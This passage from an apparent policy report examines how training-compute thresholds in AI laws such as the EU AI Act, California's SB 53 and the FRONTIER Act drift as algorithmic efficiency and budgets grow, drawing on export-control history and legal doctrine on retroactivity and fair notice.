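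Significant rules also go through the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks their costs and benefits and collects objections from other departments. OIRA usually reviews them twice, once as a proposal and once in final form. A 1993 executive order gives it 90 days for a review, and allows extensions. According to *Legal Considerations*, OIRA review typically delays a rule by several months.

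The table totals the time needed to change a compute threshold in a quick case and a slow case. The comment periods and the delays before the change takes effect are typical. The other durations are assumptions chosen to fit the ranges above.

| Step | Quick case (months) | Slow case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 2 | 7 |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 | 4 |
| Public comments | 1 | 2 |
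| Answer the comments and write the final rule | 3 | 12 |
| White House review of the final rule | 1 | 4 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 31 |

Commerce was much slower than the quick case when it tried to write a rule under Executive Order 14110. It took 317 days, more than nine months, to propose the rule and had not issued a final one when the order ended after 448 days. But Commerce was creating a new reporting system, and it should need less time to change one number in a system that already works.

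Agencies can speed up a rule by dropping the waiting period, or even the whole comment stage, if they have "good cause", meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. For example, in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security skipped the usual 30-day wait for an interim rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

Courts read the exception narrowly. An agency that had spent a year watching models pass a threshold would struggle to claim an emergency. It would have a better case if a new training method suddenly let developers reach dangerous capabilities with a tenth of the compute, and several were about to release models. The agency could then put an interim rule into force within weeks and take comments afterwards.

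Congress can also write a faster procedure into the statute by shortening or removing the comment stage, exempting the rule from OIRA review, or setting a deadline for the final version. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would instead slow threshold increases. Its 180-day wait would replace the one-month wait in the quick case, lengthening the total from nine months to fourteen.

These times are similar to those elsewhere, and only guidelines are much quicker. A European delegated act takes about 3 to 19 months from the Commission's decision. A Californian statute based on the first annual review would take effect 19 months after the department stopped accepting input, or 31 months if the bill were delayed by a year.

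### What a delay costs

Suppose lawmakers set a threshold T because models trained with that much compute have some worrying capability. Better methods then reduce the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of g each year. After one year a developer needs T/g, after two years T/g², and after d years:

T / g^d

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, matching a model that took T operations to train takes only T/g^d after d years, and a threshold still set at T misses the new model. With g = 3 and T = 10^26, a nine-month lag cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3, so a developer could reach the same capability with 4.4 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under the law. A 19-month lag cuts it by a factor of 3^1.58, or about 5.7, to 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

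The lag also includes the time a regulator takes to notice the change. If it takes nine months to notice that its threshold is out of date and another 19 to replace it, the factor is 13, and the developer needs less than 8 × 10^24 operations.

Under the formula, shortening the procedure from 19 months to nine reduces the factor from 5.7 to 2.3. A regulator with the slower procedure could get the same benefit by starting ten months earlier, so better information about training can help as much as a faster legislative procedure if it lets the regulator start sooner.

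Researchers often give efficiency gains as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed for a given result to halve. A halving time of h months corresponds to g = 2^(12/h).

| Halving time | g | Factor after 9 months | After 19 months | After 31 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 15 |
| 7½ months | 3 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 17 |
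| 6 months | 4 | 2.8 | 9 | 36 |

The choice of estimate matters little with a nine-month lag, because all four factors are below three, but with a 31-month lag the highest factor is more than nine times the lowest. A regulator with a slow procedure therefore has to know g much more accurately than one with a fast procedure, or choose a threshold with a wide margin for error.

### How large g is

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the quantity behind g. A new technique's "compute efficiency gain" is the factor by which it reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. Multiplying a model's actual compute by that gain produces its "effective compute". A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, using methods three times as efficient as those in use when a threshold of 10^26 was set, has effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. It is as capable as a model that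 would have passed the threshold using the older methods, but its legal total is still 4 × 10^25.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, gives three similar estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI put the halving time at about eight months, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues estimated gains of around threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. The 16-month figure in the table is the one the Reason Foundation used when it discussed California's law.

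An experiment from September 2026 gives a lower number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44, or g = 1.9.

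That figure may be wrong for the models these laws cover. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. They expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb poorer text. They also think newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models can't measure.

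*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. A mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A single g would then be too high for small models and too low for large ones. Scale dependence also affects the drift formula, which assumes that an improvement found at 10^26 keeps its full effect when a developer scales down to 10^25. If part of the gain is lost at the smaller scale, the developer needs more compute than T/g^d, and the gap in the law is smaller than the formula suggests.

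Most estimates of g cover only pre-training, while the laws also count later stages. If a company improves a model by adding reinforcement learning, some of the improvement comes from extra training compute rather than efficiency. But if the company lets the finished model reason for longer on each question, the legal total excludes the extra compute, and g would look higher to a regulator who compares benchmark scores with training compute.

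### What the faster fall in pretraining loss shows

In November, OpenAI published measurements of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Loss is lower when a base model gives a higher probability to the words that come next in a text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

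The size of the change depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that the two companies' figures are not directly comparable because they come from different datasets.

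Loss falls when a company uses more compute, as well as when it uses better methods or data, but g covers only the improvement at constant compute. A slope 7.1 times as steep therefore doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold. The slope is also not proportional to g. Suppose loss falls by the same amount each time effective compute doubles, and that OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 1.5-fold a year. The steeper slope would then require growth of 1.5^7.1, or about 18-fold a year. Training runs six times larger each year and a g of 3 would produce that, as would a g of 18 with no increase in the size of the runs. These cases are very different for the drift formula, and one can't tell them apart from a loss curve without knowing how much compute went into each model.

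The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break has an ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used the computing capacity that had built up. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to improve on, without insisting that it is true. The explanation fits the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

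If gw is right, the long-run value of g may not have changed much. Regulators still have some reason for concern, because the formula spreads progress evenly over time, while a company can release its accumulated improvements all at once. With g = 3, two years of improvements released together would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of nine in a single generation of models, which is too sudden for ordinary rulemaking to keep up with.

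There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Pretraining loss misses most of what reinforcement learning does because it is measured before that stage begins, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared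 open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. If it does, a regulator that tracked only loss would miss about half of the progress.

The opposite error is also possible. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long answers, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes, or loss can change while scores barely move.

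The 2026 data show that pre-training at OpenAI is producing gains again, which counts against Caputo's suggestion that it was approaching a ceiling. They also give reason to suspect that g is now higher than the older estimates, none of which covers 2026, but they don't provide a new value. For drafting purposes, a range of two to four seems reasonable, with the higher end more relevant for large models.

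### Larger budgets and the number of models covered

While efficiency lets capable models slip under a fixed threshold, rising budgets carry more models over it each year.

No model on the market had used 10^26 operations when the Biden administration chose that figure in 2023. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass it. Maldonado also cites Epoch AI's forecast of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double every year. At that rate, an agency that began a 19-month procedure when a threshold covered 30 models would finish when it covered about 80.

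By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The count relies on outside estimates for many closed models. Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the chips and training time, where companies disclose them. Otherwise it uses weaker evidence such as benchmark scores. A model that Epoch AI puts at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might be below the threshold.

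*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030 imply about 60 models above 10^26 in 2028, towards the lower end of the second range. Both forecasts date from 2025 and extend earlier trends in spending. They would be too high if companies moved compute from a few very large runs to many experiments and smaller models.

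The two drifts call for opposite changes to a threshold, so they do not cancel out. Suppose the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the lower end of the range that Erben and colleagues found, and g is 3. After 19 months, the largest runs use nine times as much compute, and a given capability needs 5.7 times less. If lawmakers chose 10^26 to pick out the largest runs, the threshold should now be 9 × 10^26. If they chose it to catch a certain level of capability, it should be 1.8 × 10^25. The first figure is 51 times the second.

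Lag therefore makes it more important for a law to state its aim. A regulator can't tell from a threshold's age alone whether it is too high or too low, and the two answers grow further apart with every month of delay. A threshold that is too low for its purpose makes extra developers write reports and frameworks, while one that is too high leaves the developer of a dangerous model without any duties.

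### Export controls on computers, 1994–2006

The United States repeatedly revised the threshold in its export controls on supercomputers. Exporters needed a licence for computers rated above a certain number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Engineers calculated this rating from a computer's specifications, without running anything on it. In 1994 the government raised the minimum rating for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

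From January 1996, US export controls on high-performance computers sorted countries into four groups. The third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and its limits at first depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian.

| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996, in force | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999, announced | 6,500 | 12,300 |
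| February 2000, announced | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000, announced | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001, announced | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002, announced | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government kept the limits unchanged for three and a half years, then announced five increases over the next two and a half years. The military limit rose 95-fold over those six years. Between July 1999 and January 2002 it grew almost fourfold a year, close to the growth rate of training compute for AI models.

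Congress slowed the process with a defence act in November 1997, which required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country in the third group. The president could raise that threshold, but the new one took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. The threshold announced in February 2000 could not apply to notifications until about August, when the government announced the next one. Because limits were rising almost fourfold a year, a new threshold was about half what it should have been by the day it took effect. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

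The shorter wait made it easier to keep the limit current, but it did not fix how the limit measured computing power. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, published *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective*. The main reason it gave was that the controls applied to individual computers, while buyers could link many weaker ones. Under that month's limits, a buyer in China could have imported twenty machines of 5,000 MTOPS each, a theoretical total of 100,000 MTOPS, without a licence, but would have needed one for a single 100,000-MTOPS machine. Lowering the limit far enough to stop this would have meant controlling ordinary office computers.

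MTOPS was also a poor guide to actual performance. It measured a theoretical maximum, and linked machines with equal ratings could perform very differently on the same problem, depending on how quickly they exchanged data. In April 2006, more than five years after the auditor's report, the Commerce Department replaced it with "adjusted peak performance". The new measure counted only operations on numbers at least 64 bits long. It weighted each operation by 0.9 on vector processors, which were common in purpose-built supercomputers, and by 0.3 on other processors. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, so a computer without vector processors could reach a peak of 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence. The government has since had to raise this limit too.

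Training compute has both kinds of weakness. A developer that distils a strong model, or builds on one that another company has trained, can produce a capable model through steps that each appear to use little compute, much as a buyer could link small computers. The laws also count every FLOP equally. The 2006 reform shows that a regulator can weight operations differently, but nobody yet has reliable weights for AI training.

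The comparison has limits because a computer's maker could calculate the finished product's rating once, from its design, whereas training compute depends on what a developer did, often over many months. It also keeps growing if the developer continues to train the model after release.

Export limits also only had to rise. As chips got faster, machines that had once counted as supercomputers became ordinary products that any foreign competitor could sell, so the government kept raising the limits. It had little reason to worry that a 2,000-MTOPS computer would be far more capable in 2002 than in 1996. By contrast, a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model every year. The FRONTIER Act's July text lets an official raise the threshold but never lower it below 10^26, a rule better suited to computer exports than to AI models.

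## Predictability for developers and rules that adjust without amendment

A developer commits its chips months before a large training run ends. If the law changes in the meantime, the developer may face duties it did not plan for or have paid for safeguards it did not need. The EU law principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their effects to be foreseeable. Under a compute threshold, a developer should be able to tell before a long run whether the finished model will carry extra duties. Quick updates make this harder unless the new rule has a sensible starting date or adjusts in a way developers can predict.

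### What a developer can know before training

The AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission after they learn that a model will pass the threshold, so the period can begin before training does. The Commission expects a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. A notification has to give the total compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

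A developer that wants to be sure of staying below the EU's 10^25 threshold needs a margin. If its real compute could be 30% above its estimate, the largest error the Commission accepts, it can plan for at most 7.7 × 10^24. If a change in the counting rule could add another 20%, that limit falls to 6.4 × 10^24. The margin matters only near the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo point out that developers usually know whether a rule covers them when their compute differs from the threshold by an order of magnitude. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^26, for example, knows it is over the EU threshold. The uncertainty mostly affects smaller developers, which may never have dealt with these rules before.

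Counting fewer activities would make the total easier to predict. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, recommend counting only the large pre-training run, partly because developers would otherwise have to measure again after every round of fine-tuning. This was a reasonable trade-off when later stages used little compute, but it now leaves out much of reinforcement learning.

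California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute, so a company can work out its status from its own plans on the first day of training. The stricter duties for large developers are less predictable because they depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. For example, a company that starts an eight-month run in June 2027 and releases the model in February 2028 can't know in June what its status will be at release, because that depends on its revenue for the whole of 2027.

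The state's Department of Technology also has to aim for definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of the working group that Governor Newsom convened, illustrates the need for verification with an earlier New York law on AI. Companies decided for themselves whether that law covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. The report also notes that outsiders can repeat a capability test, whereas checking training compute may require monitoring a developer's computers. Compute is easier to know in advance than capability, but it may be harder to check afterwards.

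### Retroactivity, legitimate expectations and fair notice

EU law distinguishes between rules that apply to the past and rules that apply to the future of something already under way. In *Racke* (1979), the Court of Justice held that a measure normally cannot take effect before it is published. Exceptions are allowed only if the measure's purpose requires it and legitimate expectations are properly respected. The Commission could therefore hardly adopt a threshold in July that made a provider guilty of failing to notify in March. But new rules normally apply at once to the future effects of existing situations, such as an unfinished training run or a model already on sale.

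A legitimate expectation usually requires a precise assurance from an authority, or some other official act that encouraged people to rely on the existing rules. In *Mulder* (1988), the Court protected a farmer who had accepted public money to stop selling milk for five years, and who then received no milk quota because quotas were based on a year when he had produced no milk. A developer that merely assumed the 10^25 threshold would last has a much weaker claim, because Article 51(3) gives notice that the threshold can change.

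*CNTA* (1975) would be more helpful to a developer in the middle of a training run. Without warning and with immediate effect, the Commission had abolished a payment that protected exporters against currency movements. The Court held that the Commission should have protected traders who were already committed to exports, unless an overriding public interest prevented it. The comparison is imperfect because those traders had licences that bound them to export, while a developer can usually shorten a run or change its plans.

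American law reaches similar results. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), an agency cannot adopt a retroactive regulation unless Congress clearly authorised it to. Congress can make civil laws retroactive, but under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) courts presume that it did not intend to.

The Constitution's due process guarantee includes a fair-notice rule that limits penalties. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the environmental agency had fined the company $25,000 for distilling a contaminated solvent before disposing of it. A federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have identified that reading with "ascertainable certainty". If an agency's reporting forms had covered only pre-training and weight updates, the agency would struggle to fine a developer for leaving out rollouts,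 even if a court later agreed that rollouts count. The agency could still require the full figure from then on.

### Two models and three starting dates

Suppose a law has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and duties like those in the AI Act, and an authority has clear power to change both the threshold and the rules for counting compute. Provider A starts training a model on 1 March 2027 and plans to release it on 1 October. The authority has told developers to leave rollouts out of the count, so A expects a total of 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. On 1 July, a new rule that counts rollouts enters into force, which raises the planned total to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

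Since April 2027, Provider B has been selling a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. On 1 October the authority raises the threshold to 10^26.

| When the new rule applies | Effect on A's model | Effect on B's model |
|---|---|---|
| To models whose training starts later | Stays outside, under the old count | Keeps its duties, while new models of the same size have none |
| To all models after six months | Duties start on 1 January 2028, three months after release | Duties end on 1 April 2028 |
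| To all models immediately | A must notify by 15 July 2027, during training | Duties end on 1 October 2027 |

If the change takes effect immediately, A could respond by training less. Once it has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, it can stay within the threshold by cutting its planned reinforcement learning from 1.6 × 10^24 to 10^24 FLOP. A would then have a slightly weaker model and no extra duties, which is probably not what the authority wanted. If A accepts the duties instead, it has three months to evaluate the model before release, but it is too late for some precautions. *The California Report* gives the example of governance practices for training data, which a developer cannot easily apply after it has used the data.

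Applying the rule only to future models gives A the most certainty. But the old count still applies to A's existing model, and one more round of reinforcement learning of the same size would bring even that count to 1.02 × 10^25. A could avoid this for a long time by using new compute for rollouts and keeping updates small. Developers would also have a reason to start runs before the new rule applied, and the authority would have to establish when each run really began.

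A transition with a separate deadline for each duty would suit A better. Notification costs little and could be due within two weeks. Evaluations could be due before release, and expensive security work some months later. A legislature could write these deadlines into the law. The European Commission could give a new threshold a later starting date, but its power over thresholds does not let it rearrange the duties. It could, however, promise lenient enforcement for a time.

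The European Commission did something similar when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act gave no such period for models still in training, and the Commission expected providers of models with systemic risk to notify it within two weeks. But it could not yet fine them, and it invited those expecting difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It also promised particular consideration for companies that had never released a model in this category. Two years is generous for a model that competitors may overtake within months, so a shorter period would probably be enough for a change in the threshold.

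B's case calls for a quicker change. If the new threshold covered only future models, B would still have to meet duties that a competitor with an equally capable new model avoided. Releasing B immediately would be fairer, but B could then relax its security at once while its model remained just as dangerous. A few months' delay would give the authority time to decide whether to keep B's model covered individually.

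Under the AI Act, B's model might still qualify as a model with systemic risk because of its capabilities, so B would want confirmation before dropping its safeguards. B could check the public list of such models, which Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to keep up to date, though the Commission can leave out confidential information.

If California lowered SB 53's threshold, the change would cause less disruption. The law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so a model already released would probably need no new report. The developer would have to start reporting serious incidents when the new law took effect.

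### Comparing a model with the most advanced ones

The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, in Article 3(64), already adjusts without amendment, because the required level moves with "the most advanced models". In principle, it includes a model that reaches the frontier with little compute and excludes one trained with much more that falls well short.

A developer can hardly apply this test before training because it has to forecast competitors' progress as well as its own. Suppose the best model scores 70 on an agreed benchmark when training starts, and the developer expects its own model to score 72. If a competitor's model scores 85 before the developer's is ready, the developer's model may not be among the most advanced. The Act does not specify which benchmarks to use or how many models count as the most advanced.

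The Commission reduces this uncertainty by relying on compute. In its reading, until a delegated act adds other indicators, a provider has to notify only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or is a sufficiently large modification of a model with high-impact capabilities. But Article 52(1) is worded more broadly and covers any model that meets the capability test. The Commission also accepts that a model enters the category, with all its duties, as soon as it has those capabilities. The developer of a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have evaluation and security duties even though the Commission did not expect a notification, and it would not know which duties applied.

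The test also works poorly for old models. A provider can contest the presumption "with its notification", and the Act's reassessment procedure covers only models that the Commission designated individually. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 may be far from the frontier by 2028, but the Act has no express procedure for removing it from the category.

### Designation and rebuttal

A developer cannot predict with confidence whether the Commission will designate a model that is below the threshold, because the Act does not give the criteria in Annex XIII fixed weights. However, the developer's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so it has not breached them before then. By contrast, if a provider passes the 10^25 threshold and fails to notify the Commission, its duties run from the day it met the condition. Six months after designation, a provider can ask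 for a reassessment if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Rebuttal is for a model that used a lot of compute but is not especially capable. The provider has to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or, despite having them, poses no systemic risk. It can do this before training, because the European Commission accepts forecast benchmark results, including forecasts based on scaling. The Commission also recommends describing the model's design, data, training methods and expected use of tools. Planned safety measures do not help, because the Commission considers them ways of managing systemic risk rather than evidence that there is none.

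Rebuttal would give developers more certainty if the Act set a deadline for the Commission's answer. Suppose a company plans to train a specialised model for four months using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission takes five months to accept the company's arguments, the company will have to meet every duty until after training ends. Even after acceptance, the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

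Designation and rebuttal can correct for a badly placed threshold, but only one model at a time. If 200 models passed 10^25 FLOP and providers contested the presumption for a quarter of them, the Commission would have 50 technical cases to decide. Raising the threshold might settle most of them at once.

### SB 1047's capability test of May 2024

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that the bill also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have judged performance using common benchmarks.

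This test automatically corrects for better algorithms, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. Under the drift formula, if efficiency triples every year, a model trained in 2027 needs 3.7 × 10^24 operations to match the 2024 standard. If efficiency doubles every year, it needs 1.25 × 10^25, and if efficiency quadruples, 1.6 × 10^24. A developer planning 5 × 10^24 operations in 2027 would be covered if the formula assumes tripling but not if it assumes doubling.

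The words "reasonably be expected" would protect a developer whose sensible forecast turned out to be wrong. But outsiders would find it hard to check the forecast against the standard, because there was no 2024 model of that size to test. An agency could have published an equivalent compute figure every year, but *Legal Considerations* warns that a court might reject such figures unless the statute expressly authorised the agency to set them.

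The test also doesn't adjust for growing budgets. Its standard stays at the 2024 level while more developers reach it, so by 2027 it could have covered many models well behind the frontier. That would be appropriate if models at the 2024 level were still dangerous, but not if the aim was to monitor the most advanced ones.

### Cost floors and tests based on the company

The final version of SB 1047 dropped the capability test and required a model to exceed a cost floor as well as the compute threshold. The floor was $100 million for a new model and $10 million for fine-tuning. The developer had to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, so a price change during the run could not alter the model's status. Outsiders could check the prices but would need the developer's compute figures to check the total cost.

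A cost floor can only remove models from coverage. It can exclude weak models that cheaper chips bring above the compute threshold, but it can't extend coverage to an efficient model below the threshold. The $100 million floor, like the one in New York's original bill, would have excluded some models just above 10^26 operations if chips rented for $1.50 an hour. The fine-tuning floor would have mattered less often. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations takes about 17 million chip-hours on H100s at half their peak speed, so the $10 million floor would exclude such a model only if the price fell below about $0.59 an hour.

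Tests based on a company's size avoid counting the compute behind each model. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a ballot initiative, lists several measures of scale, including spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, raising more than $1 billion for AI development, and training with more than 10^26 operations or above a different threshold that a new state commission sets. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a company would also have to develop or control AI systems above a capability threshold that the commission defined.

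A company usually knows well in advance whether it will spend $500 million on AI research in a year. Moving compute from pre-training to rollouts does not change the answer, and neither does distilling a model instead of training one from scratch. Outsiders would still find AI spending hard to check, but the main weakness of a spending test is that it could miss small companies that build powerful models efficiently. *The California Report* gives DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. It advises against generic company-level tests, which can also cover large firms that are only experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending would largely avoid covering those firms.

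### Fallback values and expiry dates

Fallback values like those in Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 prevent a gap in the law, but they let an agency leave an old number in place indefinitely.

An expiry date would put pressure on the agency to decide. Suppose a threshold expires on 1 January 2028 unless the agency renews it. A developer that starts an eight-month run in October 2027 cannot tell whether it will have any duties at release. If the threshold lapses only because the agency missed the deadline, even dangerous models may escape those duties. A legislature could avoid this by providing that the definition in force when training starts governs the model until a fixed date after release.

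A scheduled threshold would be easier to plan around. A law could set 10^26 for runs starting in 2027, 4 × 10^26 for 2028 and 1.6 × 10^27 for 2029, and let an agency replace a figure with a year's notice. Developers would know the default years ahead. However, the schedule would track rising budgets only as accurately as lawmakers had forecast them, and it would worsen the efficiency problem by exempting increasingly capable models. A schedule would therefore suit a law aimed at the largest runs, if an authority could designate dangerous models below the threshold.

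| Design | Who can apply it before training? | Who can verify the result? | What drift does it correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the most advanced models | Developers, but only by forecasting competitors' results | Anyone with access who can run the benchmarks | Better efficiency and larger budgets |
| Designation below the threshold | Nobody with certainty | The Commission | Better efficiency, including distillation |
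| Rebuttal of the presumption | The provider, using forecasts, subject to the Commission's decision | The Commission | Larger budgets and cheaper compute |
| Performance of a 10^26 model from 2024 | Developers, roughly | Nobody directly | Better efficiency |
| Cost floor | Developers | Those with the compute figures | Cheaper compute |
| Company's AI spending | The company | Auditors with access to its accounts | Changes in training methods |
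| Scheduled compute threshold | Developers | Those with the compute figures | Larger budgets, at the forecast rate |

### Arguments for flexibility and stability

*Legal Considerations* favours having agencies update the rules over passing new statutes, with clear authority from Congress and, where necessary, faster procedures. Arnold and Bernardo call updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy", because without it a law may soon stop covering the models it was written for. They want agencies to review the rules regularly and to be able to act between reviews. Acting between reviews would make the schedule less reliable, but a legislature could limit it to specific emergencies.

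Leaving a threshold unchanged also creates uncertainty, because developers expect it to change but do not know when. A threshold that rises fourfold every year is easier to plan for than one that stays fixed for three years and then rises 64-fold. This is a reason to update thresholds frequently, but only if the updates follow a known method.

Arnold and Bernardo also suggest that a developer might be exempt from some duties for an individual model that has fallen out of use, or that has not contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. Such exemptions would fill the AI Act's gap for ageing models, but they would be less useful before training because the evidence comes from deployment.

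Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, goes further, proposing that Congress direct the Commerce Department's CAISI to consult the private sector, develop a definition based on capabilities, and keep it current. Maldonado describes overly broad coverage as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and worries that the definitions in different laws will diverge further. A single definition would make compliance easier for a company that operates across the country, but only if the states adopted it or Congress overrode their own definitions.

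Maldonado's proposal would track risk more closely than a compute count does. Its weakness, as with any capability test, is timing. CAISI could use compute as a first filter, as Arnold and Bernardo suggest for California, but the filter would also need updating, and a very efficient model could still fall below it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds combining compute with evaluation results might improve on either alone. It also finds that researchers disagree, with some supporting compute thresholds if they are well designed, some rejecting them as poor proxies for risk, and others accepting them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. An agency with broad power could therefore change its approach sharply when its leadership or scientific advisers changed.

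The case for stability is strongest when the current rule is easy to understand. The Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours limited regulation, praises the "clear and narrow scope" that SB 53 gets from its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but accepts that the definition could improve. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, when lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power over the definition, they also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. These changes protect smaller developers from surprises, but the state would need a new law to cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

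Companies lobbying over the EU rules have also asked the Commission to stop counting compute used for synthetic data. They argue that only part of a generated dataset may reach the final training mix, and that they cannot isolate the compute behind that part. Under the Commission's rule for private data, providers also count the compute used for discarded samples, so they do not need to isolate it. But a company that kept no records when it generated the data may still be unable to reconstruct the total, which is a good reason to apply new counting rules only to data generated after a set date.

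In comments on the California working group's draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out a different gap. Companies increasingly improve their models through frequent small updates. Each may be too minor to prompt a new safety report, but together they can change a model's abilities and risks considerably. The group suggested requiring updated transparency reports at regular intervals as well as with major releases. Developers would know the dates of the regular reports in advance and would not have to decide whether the latest round of training was large enough to require one.
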